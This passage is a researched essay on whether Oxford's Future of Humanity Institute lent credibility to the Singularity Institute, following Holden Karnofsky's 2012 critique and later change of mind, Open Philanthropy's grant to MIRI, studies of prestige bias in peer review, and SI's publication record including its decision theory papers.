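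This objection led him to FHI. SI's supporters had recommended Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter to him as the clearest recent account of SI's basic position. The chapter said that building a machine that only answers questions had dangers of its own, and cited Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom. Karnofsky followed the citation and decided that they also assumed such a machine was "an agent trapped in a box". He made nearly the same complaint about Omohundro, whose definition of an AI as a system that tries to accomplish goals by acting in the world already assumed that it was an agent.

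Karnofsky's reading of the Oxford paper was a little harsh. The paper was about how people could control an oracle and use it safely, which didn't depend as much on showing that every AI would have goals. Muehlhauser and Salamon needed that argument more because they were using the paper to set aside a whole class of designs. Still, the episode is the best direct test of whether Oxford's name swayed Karnofsky. SI's chapter cited researchers at a famous university who had published in a refereed journal, and a less diligent reader might have counted this as independent support. Karnofsky read the paper and found the same assumption, again without an argument for it.

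Karnofsky thought SI's scenario was too specific. SI expected a sudden leap from ordinary software to a machine far better than people at everything, but computers already surpassed people at some tasks and were steadily adding more. Long before anyone built a general system, specialised tools might change the world so much that earlier theories of Friendly AI became useless. He also thought the distinction between intelligent and friendly might not hold up. As far as he knew, programmers could judge the intelligence of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, only by how helpful it was, so they might build friendliness into a successful AI without treating it as a separate problem. He saw an over 90% chance that SI's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant.

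Karnofsky raised other doubts, but he would have found SI's case strong enough to justify investment if these had been the only problems. He thought it was unclear when human-level AI would arrive and how powerful it would be. He also thought an unfriendly AI might prefer negotiating with people to attacking them, and compared this to people's failure to get rid of mosquitoes in many places where they would like to.

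Karnofsky therefore rejected only part of SI's argument. He mainly attacked two of its five steps, the claims that capable systems pursue goals and that a theory of Friendly AI has to come first. He concluded that SI's work would most likely make no difference, and that if it did, it would increase the danger by encouraging people to build agents.

### SI as an organisation

Karnofsky also doubted that SI was the right organisation for the task, even if its argument was sound. He thought its failure to make a clear and compelling case reflected badly on its competence, since raising awareness of the risk was one of its aims. SI also avoided tests of its ability, such as making products that people would pay for. Its supporters seemed to believe that they were unusually rational, but he saw no achievements to back this up, and he worried that the belief would lead them to dismiss critics as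 less rational. Its staff spent much of their time on LessWrong posts and rationality training, and produced few publications for their number. He also cited the 2009 theft and SI's failure to explain it properly to the public.

Karnofsky's most relevant criticism here was that SI lacked impressive endorsements. He reasoned that claims with such enormous implications, if SI argued them well, ought to win over more impressive people. SI's supporters had pointed him to Thiel and Kurzweil, but he had found no public statement in which either man agreed with SI's specific views, and their talks at the Summit made him suspect that they disagreed. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, which fits poorly with the view that AI will be catastrophic by default. Kurzweil seemed to expect safety to come from openness and strong institutions. Karnofsky wrote that perhaps they supported SI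 because they liked the Summit. Clear endorsements of SI's arguments from both men would shift his view "somewhat".

Bostrom would have met this standard better than either of them in one respect, since he had taken up the idea of friendliness in print. Yet Karnofsky did not discuss him as an endorser and never mentioned FHI by name in the review. Perhaps SI's supporters never offered Bostrom as an example. Karnofsky may also have regarded Bostrom as one of the circle whose judgement was in question, since he later recalled putting Bostrom's essay in that category.

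Karnofsky also advised people who wanted to reduce existential risk not to give to SI merely because they knew of no other organisation working on it. They could put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account that holds charitable gifts until the donor recommends a recipient, and wait. He did not direct them to FHI, which was working on the same danger and had the academic credentials that SI lacked. He may simply not have evaluated FHI, and GiveWell was careful about recommending groups it had not examined. But if he had thought of Oxford as a mark of quality in this field, he would probably at least have pointed donors towards FHI.

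### What SI answered

Muehlhauser had seen a draft of Karnofsky's post, and he agreed with its criticism of SI's past competence. In a comment under the post, he listed what SI had lacked before September 2011, including a strategic plan, a working donor database and proper bookkeeping. He admitted that most of these basics were in a beginner's guide to running a charity. When he became executive director and telephoned SI's advisers, most of them told him that nobody from the institute had ever asked them for advice.

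Two months later, in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser also conceded that the complaint about endorsements was "generally true", although he offered the leading AI textbook's discussion of Yudkowsky as something better than a celebrity's support. He wrote that, as far as he knew, SI "hasn't tried very hard" to get endorsements but was now starting to. This seems inconsistent with the staff's assurance in February 2011 that they were working on affiliations, though both statements may be true if the earlier effort was small. Either way, SI was not systematically collecting the approval of Oxford's researchers, even though Muehlhauser credited Oxford in the same reply with bringing credibility to the wider cause.

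Yudkowsky answered the point about tools in a separate post, which Muehlhauser quoted and summarised. He mainly argued that a safe tool and a safe agent would need the same kind of expert, because either system would have to build a model of the world and find in it the person it was meant to serve. He wrote that it would be a mistake to think that someone who had used machine learning to sell oranges could not use it to sell bananas. He also argued that tools had hidden dangers.

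Muehlhauser added that even if the first six teams to succeed were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh could build an agent and destroy the world. This is a good reason to doubt that tools would make everyone safe, but it does not address Karnofsky's reply that a reckless team would also ignore SI's theory.

Yudkowsky also rejected the charge that SI had overlooked an obvious solution. He wrote that other people had found different solutions obvious. Kurzweil wanted to merge people with machines, and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber favoured AIs that valued a particular kind of complexity in what they perceived. Yudkowsky also named people then leading serious attempts to build general AI, including Demis Hassabis and Looks, and said none of them thought tool AI was the obvious answer.

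Yudkowsky's defence against the charge of negligence was fair, although it did not show that tool AI would fail. He named computer scientists, inventors and science fiction writers, but nobody from FHI, which shows whom he expected Karnofsky to respect.

Muehlhauser answered the claim that SI's scenario was too specific with a broader argument that did not depend on a sudden leap. He argued that machines would eventually do most tasks, because people can copy and modify them easily, but would not necessarily do what people want. Research could already improve the odds of a good outcome, he said, and people should start before they knew exactly what form AI would take. He also mentioned one way the transition might be fast even if no AI improved itself. If computers were already very powerful when the software for general intelligence arrived, one AI could become 10 billion as quickly as somebody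 could copy a file.

This version is harder to attack, but it weakens the case for SI in particular, because the more general the problem, the less obvious it is that a small group working on a theory of Friendly AI is the world's best hope.

Muehlhauser also claimed that the danger of a Friendly AI was a reason against SI's work only if tool AI was safer. This is not quite right, because somebody might find another safer approach, and a plan with a 90% chance of catastrophe is a reason to look for one before acting. Neither side persuaded the other in 2012.

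### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

Four years later, Karnofsky described the risk from advanced AI as an outstanding cause for donors. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) summarizes his change of mind, and a longer account gives the history. In 2012 he had believed that any important topic would have a community of qualified experts. Those experts did not endorse SI, so he assumed they had strong arguments against it and weren't bothering to make them. He guessed that the missing argument was something like his distinction between tools and agents.

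After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI. They told him that most of their colleagues were uninterested in the risks that MIRI (as SI was now called) discussed, or reluctant to talk about them in case they appeared unserious. These colleagues did not seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing the risks. By June 2014 he suspected that the experts' silence did not come from justified confidence.

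Karnofsky was also talking to MIRI again. In a conversation that January (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky 2014), Yudkowsky said he had not seen any long public statement by Karnofsky on existential risk. Karnofsky replied that he preferred to think about global catastrophic risks, a broader category, and did not see a sharp distinction between the two. From conversations like this, Karnofsky learned that leading staff at MIRI and FHI rarely argued from infinitesimal probabilities. They generally expected to show that the scenarios they feared had at least a 1%, or at least a 10%, chance of happening.

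Karnofsky described the reaction to *Superintelligence* in 2014 as the most dramatic influence on his view of AI risk. The book attracted much favourable attention, including from public figures. Russell agreed that there was a "value alignment problem", a later name for roughly what SI had called the problem of Friendly AI. Karnofsky did not find the published criticisms compelling, and he came across no AI researcher who made his own argument about tools. His friends in the field had the impression that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues. A conference on AI risk in early 2015 convinced him that the strong hidden arguments he had imagined did not exist. The conference led to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, though the letter was too broad to count as an endorsement of the book.

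A rough calculation shows why the book mattered. Suppose that in 2012 he put the chance that experts held a strong unpublished counterargument at 80%, and that a widely discussed book had a 90% chance of bringing out such an argument if one existed. If no strong argument followed the book's publication, his estimate would fall to about 29%. Silence from experts who had ignored the book would barely have changed it. SI's own texts could not provide this test because AI researchers did not read them.

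Karnofsky credited several other influences, and some of them had ties to Oxford.

| What Karnofsky credited | Tie to Oxford |
|---|---|
| Talking to people who worked on AI in San Francisco | None that he mentioned |
| The reaction to *Superintelligence* | FHI's director wrote it and Oxford University Press published it |
| Russell's agreement about value alignment | None; Russell was a professor in California |
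| The 2015 conference and open letter | None in his account; the Future of Life Institute is a separate charity |
| Progress in deep learning and reinforcement learning | None |
| MIRI's better management | None |
| The careful reasoning of staff at MIRI and FHI | FHI's half of it |
| Carl Shulman's knowledge and critical judgement | Shulman came from SI and had written with FHI's researchers |
| Nick Beckstead, his housemate and colleague | Beckstead had worked at FHI |
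| Daniel Dewey's survey of the field in 2015 | Dewey had gone from SI's circle to a post at FHI |

The technical progress made Karnofsky less confident in tools. Deep learning trains large networks whose workings are hard to inspect, which makes it harder to see how a tool produced its advice. Reinforcement learning trains a system to act by rewarding it for good results, so an effective agent might be easier to build than an effective tool. Karnofsky had known in 2012 that both problems were possible but had thought them unlikely.

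*Superintelligence* is the most important entry with an Oxford tie, but it is hard to say how much of its success came from Oxford's name. Karnofsky skimmed the book before publication and thought its message was "very similar" to what MIRI had been saying without much success, though clearer and more careful. He predicted that AI researchers would ignore or attack it. Oxford's name had not persuaded him, and he evidently did not expect it to persuade them.

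But Karnofsky's surprise at the book's success leaves open the possibility that the name influenced some readers. They may also have responded to the better writing, or to the progress in AI that was exciting people at the time. If the name helped to get the book read, it affected him indirectly by helping to provoke the public reaction he was waiting for.

Oxford did not introduce Karnofsky to the ideas. Beckstead had argued with him about existential risk in 2010, before joining FHI, and Karnofsky had met Shulman through SI's circle by 2007 or soon after. Dewey had also known SI before FHI. Karnofsky said that living with Beckstead had exposed him to more of the community's views, but he thought his changing social circle was a relatively minor factor. He may have underestimated it, since people are not always good judges of how much their friends influence them. Oxford did give Beckstead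 and Dewey paid work on the subject, which may have kept them in the field until Open Philanthropy needed them.

He also stopped looking for the right credentials, having concluded by 2015 that no academic field had the relevant expertise. He thought the risk involved technical and social questions that did not belong to any branch of computer science. He knew of nobody who had clearly thought more about it "than Nick Bostrom or relevant staff at MIRI", which put an Oxford professor and a charity's employees on the same level.

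### The grant to MIRI

Open Philanthropy recommended a $500,000 grant to MIRI in 2016. MIRI (2016) announced it on the day Karnofsky published his summary, calling it the largest grant it had ever received and its second-largest single contribution. Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years but decided against it after reviewing MIRI's research, so the grant did not imply full agreement with SI.

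Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its best recent results and received five, all mathematical work on designing highly reliable AI systems. Four concerned logical uncertainty, which arises, for example, when a reasoner needs to estimate whether a mathematical claim is true before it has had time to prove it. Ordinary probability theory gives little guidance on how to do this.

One paper covered the remaining subject, how a computer system can reason reliably about computations like its own. Four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, reviewed the four written papers, with two advisers on each. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. He, Beckstead, Karnofsky and the advisers then met for a day to compare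 their impressions.

The reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive" overall, except for one paper on proofs about a system's own reasoning. Together, the five results seemed comparable to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. The advisers mostly did not think solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for reducing the risk, and they agreed strongly that the work was unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

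MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they would not have time for enough discussion. The prediction was therefore not much help to an evaluator. Open Philanthropy treated its own assessment as uncertain, partly because Christiano, the adviser who had thought longest about these topics, was the most optimistic about MIRI.

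It gave several reasons for supporting MIRI anyway. Few people were working on the problem full-time, and MIRI might attract more researchers with unusual ideas. Its new machine learning research might turn out better than its old agenda. MIRI had spent a lot of time on the review. It had also written publicly and in depth about value alignment as early as 2001, when very few others were doing so. The advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that this early work deserved some support.

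Open Philanthropy gave this credit to MIRI itself and did not cite its ties to FHI as a reason. It also thought that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made AI researchers more dismissive of the subject, or afraid of being linked with MIRI if they worked on it. MIRI's reputation was still a problem in 2016, after eight years of shared authors and projects with Oxford.

The judgements in the grant write-up were mainly those of Beckstead, Dewey and Karnofsky. The decision gave MIRI a third of the yearly sum it might have had and included blunt criticism of its main work, so it shows little sign that Beckstead and Dewey were favouring old friends, as their earlier posts might lead one to suspect. Their Oxford experience may have helped MIRI more subtly, because people who already took the problem seriously were deciding whether to fund work on it. The following year, Open Philanthropy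 (2017) recommended a renewal of $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year.

### Philosophers and AI researchers

In the records from 2007 to 2016, Karnofsky never cited Oxford's name as a reason to believe or fund SI. He responded to Bostrom's ideas only when they were relevant to his question.

He most likely wanted to hear from people who understood AI. Russell and the AI researchers whose reactions he followed from 2013 on could offer that expertise, but a philosophy department at Oxford could not, however famous the university. If that was his reason, a similar institute in a leading computer science department might have persuaded him much sooner.

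Karnofsky was also an unusual reader. Judging charities was his job, he was prepared to spend years on one of them, and he checked its footnotes. Donors and journalists with less time would have had more reason to rely on Oxford's name, so his case can't show how much it influenced them. He was also deciding whether SI's staff were competent to do what they proposed, and even someone who trusted Oxford completely could reasonably have said that Bostrom's post there was no evidence of that.

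## Publications with and without Oxford names

Karnofsky spent years talking to SI's staff before he made up his mind. Journal referees rarely speak to an author, and in many fields they can see who wrote the paper. Experiments on how much names influence referees give a rough idea of how much an Oxford co-author could help someone at SI.

### What a name does to a referee

In a well-known 1982 experiment, the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci took 12 articles by researchers at prestigious American psychology departments and replaced the authors with invented people at invented institutions, such as the Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential. They sent each article back to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. Three of the 38 editors and reviewers recognized a resubmission, leaving nine articles to go through review. The journals rejected eight of them, often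 for "serious methodological flaws".

Prestige seems to have got the articles in the first time, but Peters and Ceci resubmitted none under the original names for comparison, and these journals rejected about 80% of submissions. If referees had rejected articles at random at that rate, they would have rejected at least eight out of nine about 44% of the time. So the result is consistent with names mattering a great deal, but also with peer review being close to a lottery. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) provides some evidence for the lottery. A machine learning conference sent some papers through two parallel review processes, and the results implied that a second selection would have kept only 38% to 64% of the accepted papers.

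Tomkins and colleagues ran a better-controlled experiment at a conference on web search. Nearly all of the 500 papers had four reviewers, two who could see the authors' names and affiliations and two who could not. Tomkins and colleagues used the blind reviewers' marks to measure each paper's quality. Among papers of the same quality, a famous author multiplied the odds of a positive recommendation from the other reviewers by 1.63, a top-50 university by 1.58, and one of four large technology companies by 2.10.

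Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so these multipliers change the chances of middling papers most. A top university's name would raise a 50% chance to 61%, a 20% chance to 28%, and a 5% chance to only about 8%.

These figures are uncertain, and the data are compatible with a multiplier for top universities anywhere from about 1.1 to 2.3. Reviewers also bid for the papers they wanted, and those who saw the names tended to bid for papers from top universities, so they may have already known and liked the work. Two blind reviewers' marks for the same paper correlated at only 0.38, which makes them a crude measure of quality. If papers from top universities really are somewhat better, part of that difference will therefore look like favouritism. *The role of author identities in peer review* notes that other researchers have published concerns about the design.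 On the other hand, the measured effect may be smaller than usual, because the papers carried no names and even the reviewers who were shown the names saw them only on the conference website.

An older trial had more complicated results. As Tomkins and colleagues recount, the economist Rebecca Blank randomly assigned 1,498 submissions to an economics journal to referees who either could or could not see the authors' names. Authors at the top universities did about equally well either way. Authors at middling universities and outside academia did better when referees knew who they were. SI's staff were outside academia too, but Blank's non-academics were presumably often economists at central banks and government departments, whose employers' names would reassure a referee in a way that SI's would not.

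*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) found much larger effects with one finance paper written by the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, a young researcher. Of the reviewers who saw only Smith's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only Inoua's. Relative to no name, Smith's name roughly tripled the odds of avoiding rejection, and Inoua's roughly halved them.

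*Association Between Author Prominence and Peer Reviewers' Willingness to Review*, the conference abstract of the same study, reports that Huber and colleagues invited 3,299 reviewers and received 534 reports. Of those who answered the invitation, 38.5% agreed to review when it named Smith, compared with 28.5% when it named Inoua. An unknown author may have trouble getting a review at all. But the study used only one paper, in the field where Smith had won his prize, so the effect is probably near the largest a name can have.

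Studies of ordinary submissions have found smaller effects. Smirnova, Romero and Teplitskiy's *Nudging science towards fairer evaluations* covers 156,015 submissions to 57 physics journals whose publisher had begun encouraging authors to hide their names. The policy raised acceptance by 5.6% for authors with few citations and lowered it by 2.2% for the most cited. Compulsory anonymity might have changed more, since the most cited authors were less likely to hide their names voluntarily. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) compares submissions with the same reviewer scores that were close to the acceptance threshold. In 2021, 55.7% of those with an author from a top-25 institution were accepted, compared with 45.2% of the rest. By 2025, the figures were 48.3% and 44.9%. The gap did not hold up under the strictest statistical test.

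*Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (Information Matters, 2022) describes a comparison in which hiding names reduced prestige bias less than the researchers had hoped and made reviewers disagree more. *Blinding reduces institutional prestige bias during initial review of applications* (Hultgren, Patras and Hicks, 2024) found similar bias in grant-making. Reviewers for an award for young scientists in America favoured prestigious institutions less once applicants had to leave out their names and employers. If the same holds elsewhere, an Oxford address could help researchers win funding as well as get published.

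A multiplier of about 1.6 is plausible for an SI author who added an Oxford co-author in 2012. Bostrom was well known in a small field, but not a Nobel laureate writing on the subject of his prize. Suppose a journal needs two referees to recommend a paper, they judge independently, and each would recommend an unsigned paper 30% of the time. The paper then has a 9% chance of acceptance, or about 16% with an Oxford name. If an unknown sole author's name does as much harm as Inoua's did, the chance falls to about 3%. The fivefold difference between the last two figures is large, but it depends on combining the worst case from finance with a typical case from computer science. A weak paper would probably fail under any of these names.

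### What SI's authors published

Some of SI's best-placed texts did not need a stranger's approval. Yudkowsky wrote two chapters of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, published by Oxford University Press in 2008. One was the chapter on AI that the leading textbook cited. The other, *Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks*, applied psychologists' research on errors of judgement to disasters in general, so a reader could accept all of it without believing any of SI's five steps. SI's staff counted both chapters as peer-reviewed. But editors usually choose the contributors to such a book, and one of the editors was Bostrom, who had known Yudkowsky for years. Bostrom presumably wanted the chapters because he already valued Yudkowsky's work, so the experiments on referees are weak evidence about this case.

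Yudkowsky had also published work through an acquaintance with no connection to Oxford. Goertzel, SI's former director of research, co-edited the book that contained Yudkowsky's earlier chapter *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*.

The table covers the main texts that SI's staff and research associates published outside SI from 2008 to 2015. It relies mostly on SI's lists from 2012, and on *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* for the two papers from a European conference on computing and philosophy. SI's staff left those two papers off their list of peer-reviewed work.

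| Text | Where it appeared | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|
| **Co-written with FHI staff** | | |
| Shulman and Sandberg, *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010) | European computing and philosophy conference | Conference organisers |
| Shulman and Bostrom, *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) | *Journal of Consciousness Studies* | Referees |
| Armstrong and Sotala, *How We're Predicting AI* (2012) | Proceedings of the Beyond AI conference | Referees |
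| Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) | FHI technical report | FHI only |
| Bostrom and Yudkowsky, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) | Cambridge University Press handbook | Book editors |
| Muehlhauser and Bostrom, *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014) | *Think*, a Cambridge University Press philosophy journal for general readers | Referees, by SI's account |
| **In a volume co-edited by FHI's director** | | |
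| Yudkowsky, chapter on cognitive biases (2008) | Oxford University Press volume | Book editors |
| Yudkowsky, chapter on AI (2008) | The same volume | Book editors |
| **No FHI author or editor** | | |
| Shulman, *Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions* (2009) | European computing and philosophy conference | Conference organisers |
| Yudkowsky, *Complex Value Systems* (2011) | Proceedings of a conference on artificial general intelligence | Referees |
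| Dewey, *Learning What to Value* (2011) | The same proceedings | Referees |
| Muehlhauser and Salamon, *Intelligence Explosion* (2012) | *Singularity Hypotheses*, a Springer volume | Book editors |
| Muehlhauser and Helm, *The Singularity and Machine Ethics* (2012) | The same volume | Book editors |
| Yampolskiy and Fox, *Artificial General Intelligence and the Human Mental Model* (2012) | The same volume | Book editors |
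| Yampolskiy and Fox, *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2012) | *Topoi*, a philosophy journal | Referees |
| Sotala, *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences* (2012) | *International Journal of Machine Consciousness* | Referees |
| Sotala and Valpola, *Coalescing Minds* (2012) | The same journal | Referees |
| Sotala and Yampolskiy, *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2015) | *Physica Scripta*, a physics journal | Referees |

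SI's staff counted chapters in edited books as peer-reviewed. Editors may well have sent some of these chapters to outside readers, but they generally want to publish the chapters they have asked for.

Some texts fit none of the groups. MIRI published the book of the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, and Hanson was an FHI research associate. Dewey and another SI associate, Bill Hibbard, had papers at the 2012 conference on artificial general intelligence, which met in Oxford, and Dewey joined FHI that year. Even the third group has some connection to Oxford, because *Singularity Hypotheses* printed a comment by Hanson after Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter, though a critic's comment lends the chapter little support.

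Oxford did not obviously help SI's authors get into journals. Two of the six co-written texts appeared in journals, compared with four of the ten with no FHI author or editor. But Oxford or Cambridge University Press published four of the eight texts with an Oxford tie and none of the other ten. If those four were distributed at random among the 18 texts, all four would have an Oxford tie about 2% of the time. Two of the four are chapters of the same book by the same author, and counting them as one raises the figure to about 5%.

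The comparison leaves out rejected and unsubmitted papers. Suppose SI's authors had submitted 10 papers with Oxford co-authors and placed 6, and had submitted 50 without them and placed 10. The table would look the same, although the Oxford papers had succeeded three times as often. The experiments measure the rate of success, which can't be calculated from a list of publications.

Oxford's influence is also hard to separate from Bostrom's. He wrote or edited six of the eight texts in the first two groups. The other two, Shulman's paper with Sandberg and Sotala's with Armstrong, were both conference papers, and SI's people were getting into conferences without FHI. Shulman presented a paper alone at the computing and philosophy conference in July 2009, and one with Sandberg at the same conference series in 2010. That is close to a controlled test, and although a single pair can't settle much,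 SI's people evidently didn't need an Oxford co-author to get into conferences at that level.

Oxford ties also became less common over time. Three of the four texts from before 2011 had one, compared with five of the fourteen from 2011 onwards. SI was then hiring researchers and pressing its staff to publish, and eight of the 18 texts date from 2012. Early on, Oxford was SI's main way into academic print, perhaps because SI had nobody else to ask or because its staff had hardly tried. A few years later, they were publishing without Oxford fairly often.

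Some of the texts without Oxford names still had a university affiliation. Roman Yampolskiy, an SI associate and computer scientist at the University of Louisville, co-wrote three of the ten texts in the last group, including two of the four journal articles. The venues also differed. Shulman and Bostrom's article was a reply to Chalmers in the symposium on his paper, so Chalmers had already persuaded an editor that the subject was worth a journal's space.

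The co-written texts also covered somewhat different topics from the others: the ethics of AI, the record of past predictions, and what evolution can tell us about the difficulty of building a mind. A sceptical academic could discuss all of these without accepting that disaster was likely. Bostrom may have steered his co-authors towards such subjects, in which case Oxford helped through its researchers' judgement more than its name. Counting citations instead of publications would not remove these problems, because Yudkowsky's chapters had seven more years to collect citations than Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey, and a popular textbook referred students to one of the chapters.

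An Oxford affiliation did not make all of FHI's work suitable for journals. FHI published *Racing to the Precipice*, which names two of its staff on the cover, in its own report series. According to FHI's *Archived Papers*, the series was for work that was too brief, too technical or too "far from the mainstream interest" for a journal. It had nine reports by the end of 2013.

If Oxford's name had helped only by influencing referees, it would have added little to SI's publication list. If each of the five co-written texts that appeared outside FHI had a 61% chance of publication with the Oxford name and a 50% chance without it, the name would have gained SI about half a publication. Bostrom's invitation to write for an Oxford University Press book added more, because it gave Yudkowsky two chapters in a place where nobody else was likely to ask him to write.

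### The decision theory papers

SI's work on decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, shows more clearly what an academic partner could add. SI's researchers tried to publish closely related ideas alone, through a hired philosopher, and with an academic co-author.

The main puzzle is Newcomb's problem. Someone offers you two boxes. One holds $1,000. The other is closed and holds $1 million if a very reliable predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take only the closed box get $990,000 on average, and people who take both get $11,000. But the money is already in place when you choose, so taking both always gets you $1,000 more than taking only the closed box would. Causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it causes, therefore recommends taking both. Evidential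 decision theory, which judges an act by what it is evidence for, recommends taking only the closed box.

Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) offered a third view. He proposed that an agent should treat its choice as the output of a computation that other things may also depend on. The predictor has in effect worked out the same computation, so an agent that decides to take one box can expect to find it full. Under his theory, two people who reason alike also cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. When nobody is modelling the agent, the theory gives the same answers as causal decision theory. The subject mattered to SI because a machine that can copy itself, or that others can inspect, would often meet agents able to predict it.

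SI published the report itself. An early reader complained that it never gave the formal statement of the theory it promised, and that his copy ended with a note that the manuscript had been cut off. Nobody at SI seems to have expected a journal to take it in that form, because it was roughly 200 pages long and a journal article has room for 20 or 30.

In 2012 Muehlhauser tried to commission the article. SI awarded the philosopher Rachael Briggs $20,000, more than half of what Salamon had earned from SI in a year, to write an introductory paper on the theory for one of a list of journals. Briggs's CV lists a doctorate from MIT, a postdoctoral post at the University of Sydney until 2012, and research fellowships at two other Australian universities from that year, so the grant had no Oxford connection.

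When Muehlhauser described the grant on LessWrong, readers openly discussed what it bought. One thought the most valuable part might be a respected name and an affiliation good enough to get the paper into a journal. Another guessed that a single paper by Briggs would attract more attention from philosophers than dozens by other people. Others worried that no author can promise that referees will accept a paper. When someone asked what would happen if Briggs decided the theory didn't work, Muehlhauser answered that making the theory clear enough to attack properly would already complete at least half of SI's work.

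The readers' comments show that in 2012 SI's supporters thought SI could buy academic credibility from any good philosopher. But the commission apparently produced no published paper on the theory. According to MIRI's *September 2012 Newsletter* (2012), a new researcher, Alex Altair, was already writing one. MIRI published Altair's paper itself in 2013 and recommended it as a short introduction for philosophers and others, which is close to what Briggs was supposed to supply.

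MIRI went on publishing its own work on decision theory. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015), both MIRI staff members writing without an outside co-author, argued that neither standard theory would do for a very capable AI. FHI's record on this kind of question was not much better. Armstrong's work on a decision theory for people unsure who or where they are appeared in FHI's own report series in 2017.

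Yudkowsky and Nate Soares then rewrote the theory as functional decision theory and sent it to a philosophy journal, which rejected it after a round of revisions. One of its referees, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, explained why in a blog post, *On Functional Decision Theory*. He knew who Yudkowsky was and admired much of his writing on LessWrong, so Yudkowsky's name had not made him hostile to the paper. He disagreed with the theory but said this was no reason to reject a paper, since published papers rarely convinced him either.

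Schwarz's disagreement is clearest in a case of blackmail. Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer wants $1 to keep quiet. Under functional decision theory, you should refuse, because a blackmailer who could predict a refusal would probably not have bothered you. Schwarz thought this advice insane, because you are already being blackmailed and paying $1 would save you. He admitted that neither side could prove the other wrong from neutral premises.

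The grounds for rejection were mostly the writing and the argument. He thought the paper made a significant point, but that it was unclear, was not placed correctly in the existing literature and did not support its main claims. For example, some passages suggested that the agent should ask what would happen if it took one box, and others that it should ask what would happen if the theory recommended taking one box. These questions have different answers. If the agent sees that the box is empty, taking it gets the agent nothing. But if the theory had recommended taking one box, the predictor would probably have filled it.

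Schwarz raised a deeper problem about the second question. A theory gives one answer to a given problem, just as a sum has one total. To consider what would happen if it gave another answer, the agent has to suppose something mathematically false. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, including that the box is full and that it is empty, so the agent could not compare its options. Yudkowsky and Soares had admitted they did not know how to handle such suppositions and called this their main open question. He thought such a large gap needed more discussion than they gave it.

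An Oxford address on the title page would not have answered any of these complaints. Even if the name had multiplied the odds of a generous review by 1.6, the paper would still have lacked an account of impossible suppositions. A co-author trained in decision theory could have helped a good deal by connecting the paper to work the referee expected it to discuss and separating the two questions. People who attribute an academic co-author's success to prestige easily overlook this kind of help.

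In 2020 the *Journal of Philosophy*, one of the discipline's leading journals, published *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper defending the theory. Soares wrote it with Benjamin Levinstein, a philosopher at the University of Illinois. They built it around a puzzle that decision theorists had discussed since the 1970s, in which a man tries to escape Death by travelling to another city, but Death has predicted where he will go. The paper appeared ten years after Yudkowsky's report. Unlike the report, it had an academic author, started from a puzzle that philosophers recognised, and did not carry Yudkowsky's name, so nobody can tell which of these three differences got it published.

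## What happened to both reputations after 2014

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* reached a much larger public in 2014 than journal articles about decision theory had, and it gave many of SI's arguments an Oxford professor's name and an Oxford publisher. Reactions to the book are some evidence of whom the Oxford name helped, but two later events are more useful because they separated the arguments from that name. Oxford closed FHI in 2024, and the next year Yudkowsky and a colleague at MIRI, as SI was now called, published a bestseller with a commercial publisher.

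### The reception of *Superintelligence*

The American edition of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out on 3 September 2014, and later that month it ranked 1,284th among all books on Amazon. Its Amazon page carried an endorsement from Russell, who wrote that Bostrom had made a persuasive case that the impact of AI was "perhaps the most important issue the human race has ever faced". Elon Musk had recommended the book on Twitter in August, and Bill Gates praised it too. Sam Altman, who had recently taken charge of the start-up investor Y Combinator and would later run OpenAI, called it "the best thing I've seen" on the risk from AI, as Ough recounts. In October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee, and the following month the *New Yorker* published a long profile of him.

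None of these remarks mentions Yudkowsky or MIRI. That same November, Doof Media (2015) offered an explanation in a blog essay. The essayist wrote that for a decade the leading voice on AI safety had been Yudkowsky, "a very smart man with no compelling credentials", and that critics could dismiss him as a high school dropout who wrote Harry Potter fan fiction, whatever the merit of his arguments. Now the subject had a book by an "OXFORD PROFESSOR OF PHILOSOPHY", and the essayist listed Musk, Gates, Hawking and Russell among the people it had influenced.

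This is about as plain a statement of the borrowed-credibility theory as anyone made at the time, but the four names don't fit it well. Three of the four had voiced their worries before the book came out. In his 1995 textbook, Russell had asked what would happen if AI succeeded. In the spring of 2014, he and Hawking published the article on superintelligence with two other scientists. It listed MIRI alongside FHI among the few institutes doing serious research on the subject. That June, Musk told an American television interviewer that he had invested in an AI company partly to keep an eye on a dangerous technology.

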